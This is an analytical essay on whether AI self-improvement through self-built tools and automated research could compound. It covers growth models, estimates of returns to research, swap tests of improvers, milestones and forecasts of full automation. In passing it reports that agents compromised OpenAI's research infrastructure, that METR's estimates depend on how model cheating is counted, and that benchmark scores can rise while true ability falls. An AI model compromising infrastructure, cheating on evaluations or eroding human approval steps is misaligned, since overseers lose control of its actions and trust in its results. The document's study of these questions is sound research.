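Let *m* be the follow-on ratio. If the first round brings a gain *g*, the second brings *mg*, the third brings *m*²*g*, and so on. When *m* is below 1, these gains add up to

*g* + *mg* + *m*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *m*).

Suppose new tools make a team 20% faster and *m* is 0.3. The next three rounds add 6%, 1.8% and about 0.5%, and the total levels off near 29%. Compounding makes the total gain over 40% larger than the initial 20%, but about nine tenths of that increase comes in the first two follow-on rounds.

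The ceiling rises steeply as *m* approaches 1. With the same first-round gain of 20%, the ceiling is 40% if *m* is 0.5 and 200% if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is exactly 1, every round adds another 20% and there is no ceiling. If *m* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

The ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's can change over time. In Yudkowsky's example of a company with successive gains of 50%, 10% and 1%, it falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The speed of progress also depends on how long each round takes. With a ratio of 0.5 and weekly rounds, a team gets nearly all of its total gain within two months. With a ratio of 1.1 and yearly rounds, the total gain has no ceiling, but the yearly gain takes about seven years to double.

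### When AI does the research

The long route runs through research and better models. Economists describe loops of this kind with a growth equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much useful work, and let *R* be research effort. The speed at which *A* improves is

*A*′ = *cR*^*a* *A*^(1 − *b*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* describes how much extra researchers help. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

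*A*′/*A* = *cR*^*a* / *A*^*b*.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* stays the same while *A* rises, so growth slows. If *b* is 1, for example, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* (and adjusting the constant) gives

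*A*′/*A* = *cA*^(*a* − *b*).

The growth rate now rises with *A* if *a*/*b* is above 1. Forethought calls this ratio *r* and defines it as the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

A toy model from Forethought illustrates the condition. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first researcher's first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

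Taken literally, the second case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but the model doesn't predict when.

The table shows what different values of *r* would mean if *a* is 1 and the first doubling takes one month, as in Forethought's illustration.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
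| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | Under 3 months |

Even with an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down. For the first few doublings, the starting speed can matter more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

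### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Forethought relies mainly on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got an *r* of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

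Forethought raises these figures by up to a factor of two because better training also combines with better prompts, harnesses and further training, and by up to another factor of two because new software can do things that old software couldn't do at all. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers' computing power also grew every year, which may have produced much of the past progress.

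Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, cite a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

On this evidence, the answer seems about equally likely to be above or below 1. Each of Forethought's adjustments is large enough to move it across 1, and none comes from a direct measurement. The best data concern image recognition, not language models. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, since it leaves out how good they were and how many experiments they could run.

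All these estimates are for research done entirely by AI. In that case *r* is also the follow-on ratio, because in this model a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises software quality by about *r*%, which raises the AI's research effort by the same percentage. While people still do part of the work, only AI's part grows as the software improves. If human and AI work can partly substitute for each other, the follow-on ratio is roughly *r* times AI's share.

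Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, which gives a rough figure for AI's share. With that share and an *r* of 1.2, the follow-on ratio is about 0.31, so a 20% gain would again grow to about 29%. The true share may be higher, because Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead. With the same *r*, the ratio would pass 1 when AI's share reached about 83%. With an *r* of 2, it would pass 1 above 50%, and with an *r* of 0.5, it would never reach 1.

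Better AI can also design better chips, which adds a second loop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology has an *r* of about 4 after several adjustments, and they raise their estimate of the chance of acceleration to about 75% when software and chip design improve together. But each round of chip improvement takes much longer, since a finished chip design can take about a year to come into use, while a new kernel can take only days.

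### Weak links

In the growth equation, research is one kind of work, and AI does either all of it or a share that can make up for the rest. In weak-link models, economists instead assume that a process needs many different tasks and the slowest ones hold it back. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have used such a model to argue that automation will speed up economic growth only gradually.

Suppose research consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and agents get twice as fast at nine of them in every round. People still do the tenth.

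| Round | Speed of the whole project | Gain over the previous round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.8 times | 82% |
| 2 | 3.1 times | 69% |
| 3 | 4.7 times | 53% |
| 4 | 6.4 times | 36% |
| 5 | 7.8 times | 22% |

The agents double their speed every round, but the project speeds up by less each time and can never run more than ten times faster than it did at the start. This is Amdahl's law applied once per round. The example is optimistic because it assumes that the agents keep doubling their speed. If their improvement also depends on how fast the project runs, the slow task will limit that improvement too.

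The ceiling disappears as soon as agents can do the tenth task, so the argument is strong only for tasks that people will still have to do for a long time. Research judgement is the most likely one, because models are still weak at it when they don't get quick scores.

### The ceiling of a fixed model

On the short route, an agent improves its tools and harness while the model stays the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop. Better tools let the same model do more, but changing the harness doesn't make the model itself more capable.

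The proof starts from the fact that a maximum score limits an agent's total gains. If the maximum is 1 and an agent starts at 0.6, its later gains can't add up to more than 0.4, so they have to shrink towards zero. This is true of any score with a maximum, whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help predict how soon the slowdown comes.

One hypothesis is that new tools can widen the set of changes an agent can make, even if the model never changes. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then keep it for later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. If so, the model still limits how far the agent can improve, but gains need not shrink steadily as the agent approaches that limit. An auditor who checks only whether a company has retrained its model could therefore miss a period of rapid improvement.

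Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked for the slowdown in two kinds of data. They first had two Claude models revise their fixes for 55 software problems over four rounds. With the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the best score so far rose by an average of 15.6 points in the second round, 6.8 in the third and 2.9 in the fourth. But scores on problems the agent had already solved couldn't rise any further, and the remaining problems were harder, so the gains might have shrunk even without any ceiling.

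Another dataset covers 401 programming sessions at a software company where people worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. People also make large changes first and polish later, so the data don't show that a fixed model causes the changes to shrink.

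The paper proposes an experiment that could settle the matter, but its authors haven't run it. The same model would work with four harnesses:

- one with no tools
- one that can run tests
- one that can also search the code
- one that can also write tools and keep them for later rounds

The researchers would run every round, even after a success, and record both the gain per round and the share of problems that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If new tools let the agent solve problems it otherwise couldn't, this share should be higher with the better harnesses, and it should keep rising during a run only with the last harness. If the share is the same for all four harnesses, the tools only help the agent reach the same solutions sooner.

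Some results already suggest that tools can expand what an agent can do. For example, Live-SWE-agent wrote a program for reading library records, which let it open files it couldn't otherwise read. But gains compound only if the new abilities help the agent make its next tool, and this program is mostly useful for reading library records.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) tested how much models improve over repeated rounds when they can keep only files they made themselves. The models played chess, Go, the board game Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. Some improved much more than others, and the gains often carried over only partly to conditions they had not practised in.

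The ceiling a fixed model sets for tools lasts only until the company trains a better model. Compounding over several years therefore has to come mostly from the long route, where each new model can raise the ceiling for later tools.

### Overlapping S-curves

Davidson and colleagues accept that no feedback loop accelerates forever. They describe accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve, which is flat at first, then steep, then flat again near some limit. One of their examples is the world's population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people had more ideas for growing food, and the extra food could feed more people. Population growth has since slowed.

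People who expect AI progress to keep accelerating can reply to the objections by arguing that AI's help with each kind of research work follows its own S-curve. AI is at first too weak to help, then a little more ability brings a lot more help, and eventually few improvements remain. Overall progress can keep speeding up while some curves flatten, as long as enough others are starting to rise.

The evidence on tools fits this picture fairly well. Kernels for an old and thoroughly tuned chip seem to be near the top of their curve, since CUDA-L2 beat the best option in Nvidia's library by only 11%. Kernels for a new chip are lower down, and automated experiment loops are lower still. Cleaning training data may also have a lot of room to improve, because there is far too much data for people to read and much of the work is simple enough for small models. Choosing original research ideas is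 still close to the bottom.

A delay also hides part of the benefit, because a model gains from the tools that existed during its development. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, so AI-led research contributed little to this year's earlier models. Models now in development should benefit more.

This is the best reason to doubt that the small gains measured so far, such as the 1% from AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, are typical of what will follow. But nobody knows how much each of the remaining curves will add. Ten new kinds of work that each add 1% would make research only about 10% faster, and we can't tell which kinds matter from a list of things that AI has only just begun to do. The gains also add up only if progress in one kind of work can make up for slowness in another. If every project needs all of them, the kind with the least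 progress will limit the overall speed.

### Whether improved agents make better improvements

A test of the short route should compare improvers, not just the agents they produce, because an agent can get better while its improver stays the same. An improver is whatever proposes and selects the changes to an agent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a swap test, in which researchers give an old and a new improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then test the agents that each produces. To show compounding, they would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage of each new improver keeps growing.

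The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) seemed to provide early evidence that an AI agent can get better at improving itself. It reached 50% on SWE-bench, while a version in which the original agent made all the edits reached only 39%. DGM's creators attributed the difference to compounding, in which earlier improvements help the agent make later ones.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. The average edit in the main run raised the score by 1.1 points, and a typical edit fixed about 7 problems out of 58 and broke about 6. The paper then simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. By keeping the best versions, the simulation typically reached 51%, almost exactly the real result.

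This doesn't prove that DGM's edits were random, and He points out that other explanations remain possible. Agents that edited themselves produced working versions more often than the original agent. But a search can raise a score from 20% to 50% without its improver getting any better, so a rising score is poor evidence for premise 4.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from several of the researchers behind DGM, provides a more direct test. It combines an agent that does tasks and an agent that improves it into one program, and lets the improver rewrite both. The researchers first had the system improve itself on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved it to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, keeping the improver fixed so that it couldn't learn anything new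 about improving. The table shows the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| What the researchers carried over | Gain after 50 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The practised task agent | 10 points |
| The practised improver | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

With both carried over, the gain averages about 1.3 points per round, and nearly all of it depends on the improver. The improver had also built tools for its own work, including a program that recorded every version's scores and calculated whether they were rising, and a memory of what had worked, what had gone wrong and what to try next. This is one of the clearest cases so far of an AI making tools that help it make further improvements.

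The 63-point gain is misleading, though, because part of it came from fixing the format of the starting agent's answers, which had given it a score of zero. In a longer experiment, the improvers could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds. The practised system reached 64% and one that started from nothing reached 61%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both gained about 0.3 points per round. Practice seems to have given the first system a head start that the other could largely make up.

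When the researchers started from a good grading program written by people, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, about one point per 50 rounds. Zhang and colleagues call their results a step towards self-accelerating improvement but accept that they haven't established it.

### Later tests

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) ran a small swap test with a simulated robot arm. A model controlled the arm under written rules, and the same model revised those rules by following a set of instructions. These instructions were the system's method of improvement, and it could rewrite them too. The arm had to finish each task within 14 requests to the model, and the system mostly learned to fit more movements into each request.

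In a first attempt, three rewritten methods did slightly worse than the original because they contained too much advice about this robot. The researchers then required the method to make sense for any robot, and one new version did much better. They ran the old and new methods three times each from the same starting rules and tested the results on kinds of task that neither had practised.

| Method | Passes out of 99 in each run | Runs that improved on the starting rules |
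| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting rules, no improvement | 42 | None |
| Original method | 42, 82, 42 | 1 of 3 |
| Rewritten method | 79, 84, 66 | 3 of 3 |

The new method succeeded more often, but its best result was hardly better than the old method's best. The advantage could also be luck. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so chance alone would put all three runs of the new method ahead of all three runs of the old one 5% of the time. The actual lead was less clear-cut, and chance alone would produce one at least as large 15% of the time. On a second set of tasks, the figure was 10%. In this system, most of the gain came from the first one or two accepted changes to the rules, after which progress levelled off.

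In a similar test of AIDE², an improved agent and the human-tuned agent each ran the search three times. Srikanth and colleagues report that the final average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to tell apart.

These tests give little support to a follow-on ratio near 1, but they are too small to rule out a modest one. Each run of an improver is a long, expensive search, and a convincing comparison needs many runs on both sides. Three runs would probably not be enough to detect an improver that was 10% better, though a gain of that size could matter a great deal over many rounds.

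More rounds of tool-building don't help if the benchmark is faulty. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an agent's benchmark score can rise in every round while its true score falls. Suppose an agent can solve 90 of 100 tasks given enough time, but only 50 within the benchmark's time limit. A rewrite of the agent that solves 55 within the limit but only 85 overall would count as progress, and the same can happen in the next round. The paper recommends occasionally testing the agent with a larger budget.

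### What the surveys found

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver. Nearly all of these included some relevant comparison, but only 4 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget for the comparison. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22% tested results from at least two complete reruns, which means many of the others could have reported one lucky run.

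Two broader surveys from 2026 reach compatible conclusions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, from September, reports that systems have become better at making improvements in limited settings, but it finds no reliable acceleration. The main obstacles it names are the quality of feedback, changes that interfere with one another, and the lack of independent checks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November) points out that an unchanging improvement process can keep producing better agents. A series of stronger agents is therefore not enough to show that the process itself has improved.

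Both surveys deal mostly with published systems, many of which keep the model fixed or retrain a small one. The long route inside AI companies is harder to study. In Anthropic's repeated speed test, newer models write much faster code, and METR thinks the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled, but people still did most of the research behind those models. A swap test of the long route would require a company to develop the same generation of models twice, once with the old tools and once with the new ones.

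## How soon this could happen

Premise 5 is that AI systems will speed up automation within years, not decades, by building tools. Some parts of this process are well under way and others have barely begun, so the table divides it into five milestones. "Research infrastructure" here means the shared software researchers use to run training jobs and experiments.

| Milestone | Reached by December 2026? | What would settle it |
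| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents write tools and reuse them | Yes | Tools in daily use, such as Amazon's, already settle it |
| AI writes most research infrastructure | Very likely at Anthropic, probably at OpenAI | Figures for infrastructure code alone, along with the hours people still spend on it |
| AI-built harnesses beat the best human-built ones on held-out tasks | Against one strong rival, but not in general | An open contest with the same model, equal budgets and newly written tasks |
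| AI chooses which tools to build | Within single tasks, but not for a research programme | A trial in which agents and engineers each choose what to build, and the company measures what it saves |
| The loop runs without people | No | A model trains a successor as good as the one its company would have made, and the successor does the same |

### Where the milestones stand

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code in September. That figure covers the whole company, but the share is unlikely to be much lower for infrastructure, most of which is ordinary software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. In January, code for research and infrastructure was already the largest part of what the agents produced, and the amount has grown since. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main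 technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. These changes are better evidence than a count of lines, because they suggest that agents have taken over work that people used to do.

AI agents are less reliable on the hardest code. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports newer figures from OpenAI: agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. AI can therefore write most of the infrastructure, while people still write or fix the parts that cause the most trouble.

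AIDE² is the best evidence on harnesses, but it was compared with only one company's agent, and every task had a numerical score. In a fairer contest, people and AI systems would each submit a finished harness, and the organisers would then write new tasks and run every harness on the same model. This would be fairly cheap to organise, and AI-built harnesses could plausibly win in 2027, at least on work that a program can score.

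Agents already choose which tools to build, in a limited sense. UCT files its own build tickets, and the improver in *Hyperagents* decided to write a program to track scores. In both cases the agent had a goal and could see what was blocking it. Choosing tools for a research programme also requires judging which experiments will matter next year.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. But people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI described its own research in almost the same words in September, and added that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The primer is meant partly to explain what evidence would help governments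 and the public follow these changes. OpenAI goes further and argues that the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a one-page plan can determine a month of coding. In a better test, OpenAI would give agents and engineers the same records of how researchers spend their time, the same budget and no list of tools to build. After three months, it could compare how many hours and how much computing each group's tools had saved.

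The last milestone is much further off. Even in AIDE², people chose the tasks, scores and budgets, and the models stayed the same throughout. To reach it, agents would also have to train the next model. Clark cites PostTrainBench, which tests one part of this by having agents give small open models further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. Agents have probably improved since, but training a small model is much easier than training one that a leading company would sell.

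### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals that he called "plausible": "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the intern goal, "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. It also reported "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal.

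Whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how strictly one interprets the word "can". In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. An assistant like this is useful, and the definition allows for human direction, but nobody could give it several days of work and expect it to finish unaided.

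OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI's figure measures running time, not output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

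The same figure allows a rough check of a February forecast. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands "within a year or two", and then to hundreds of thousands. If agents' running time counts as labour, OpenAI's research workforce had roughly quadrupled by August. That is close to the predicted path if an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's, which it probably isn't yet.

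Use of agents could rise a good deal further without better models. In August, OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of model time a day, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. If a typical researcher learned to work as the top tenth do, their use would rise more than tenfold. But there may not be enough chips for this, and the extra use may be less valuable per dollar than the first $600.

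### Predictions for the end of 2026

In his spring post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a "50%-reliability time horizon of years to decades" on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, he expected a time horizon of only hours or days.

His estimate for March already ranged from a month to several years. Time horizons, as measured by METR, doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and at that rate they would grow roughly sevenfold in ten months. A horizon of one month in March would be about seven months now, and the prediction would fail, while a horizon of six months would be about three and a half years, and the prediction would hold.

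Greenblatt expected growth to be faster than that, because an agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes has no obvious point where it must stop. Each doubling then becomes easier than the last. The prediction therefore seems more likely right than wrong, but testing it properly would require many projects known to take people years.

Clark also mentions a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it reasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. Reaching 100 would take slightly more than three doublings, or nearly 11 months at the 2025 rate, so Cotra was in effect predicting that the trend would continue. Whether the forecast proves correct may depend on how METR counts cheating, which made a large difference to its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

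### Forecasts of full automation

Most published forecasts concern the last milestone. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains why forecasters find it so important. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. AI systems can be copied, so automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more people.

The forecasts don't all define full automation the same way. Greenblatt distinguishes it from "parity", a term he takes from Cotra. A company reaches parity when it would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. People may still be very useful at that point, whereas under full automation, losing them would slow the work by only about 5%.

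| Forecaster | Date | What is to happen | Forecast or target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark | May 2026 | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
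| Cotra | Cited by Greenblatt in spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

Clark's "reluctant" view is that there is "a likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He reasons that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, and that engineering accounts for most progress. If models keep improving as they grow, they may also become creative enough to replace people in finding new research directions. He didn't expect fully automated R&D in 2026, but he thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least on a small scale.

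Greenblatt's estimate for full automation was about 15% until he nearly doubled it in February and March. He raised it because several new models had beaten his expectations and he had seen agents complete software projects worth months or years of human work. He also found that fairly simple changes to the harness made existing models much more useful on very large tasks. This last reason is directly relevant to self-made tools, since agents can make such changes themselves.

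He also gives reasons for caution. He thinks judgement improves mostly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that progress there is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. At the current rate, he thought AI was "at least several years away" from using expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human experts. He expects growth in computing power to slow within about three years, as chip production or investment reaches its limits.

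Part of the gap between 60% and 26% comes from different definitions. Clark's forecast could come true if a system was plausibly able to build its successor, even if its company never let it try. The rest seems to be a disagreement about judgement, and Greenblatt has the stronger case there. TASTE and Epoch AI's training experiment, both published after his post, found the same weakness he had seen in his own projects. He says his numbers are unstable, so the difference between 26% and 30% doesn't mean much.

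Greenblatt and Clark both wrote before METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which suggests earlier dates. Mowshowitz argues that a doubled pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. He says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. According to his summary, METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

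An extrapolation like this depends heavily on the curve chosen. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 95% around the start of 2028. If it follows an S-curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, it will reach 95% around March 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. In either case, people would still be supervising most of the work, because on this scale, Claude counts as leading a task well before it can do the task alone.

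The companies that supply much of this evidence also have money at stake. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's report, which he describes as commissioned by Anthropic, came out shortly before the company was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. These interests are a reason to want more figures that outsiders can check, but they don't justify dismissing the forecasts, since Greenblatt works for a nonprofit and still gives a probability far too high to ignore.

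### What the dates imply for tools

Full automation would include tool-building, because a company that still needed researchers to notice which tools were missing couldn't do without them. But agents could write every tool a laboratory uses while people chose all its experiments, and most of the forecasts in the table would not have come true.

Greenblatt's median of early 2031 for parity is a poor guide to when tools that AI systems build for themselves will matter. He expects agents to become extremely good at work that is easy to check, which includes building many internal tools, years before parity. Agents already do much of this work. Someone can expect full automation in the 2030s and still expect large savings from tools in 2027.

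An early date for full automation wouldn't show that AI-built tools had caused it. Companies might get there mostly by training larger models on more chips, with the tools adding a few per cent. Most of the forecasts rest on general trends in what models can do, and none includes an estimate of how much tools contribute.

If parity comes early, the next step would probably follow sooner than Greenblatt's median dates imply. His median for AI that beats top experts in every important field of research is about three and a half years later than his median for parity. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects a typical gap of only about 1.75 years. The figures differ because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up in the later median.

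### Delays that companies choose

Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down. Companies may also slow down voluntarily. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Kahn reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on how far companies can trust their monitoring of AI systems.

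A restriction on one model may cause less delay than it appears to. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity on other models.

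Companies may also decide not to reach the final milestone. OpenAI describes its 2028 goal as a researcher that works "under human supervision", and Pachocki wants people to remain part of the improvement process. A company could have a system able to run the whole loop and still require a person to approve each new model. A week for approval would hardly affect the pace if the rest of the cycle took six months. But if the rest took two weeks, approval would take up a third of every cycle, and the company would be under strong pressure to shorten the approval.
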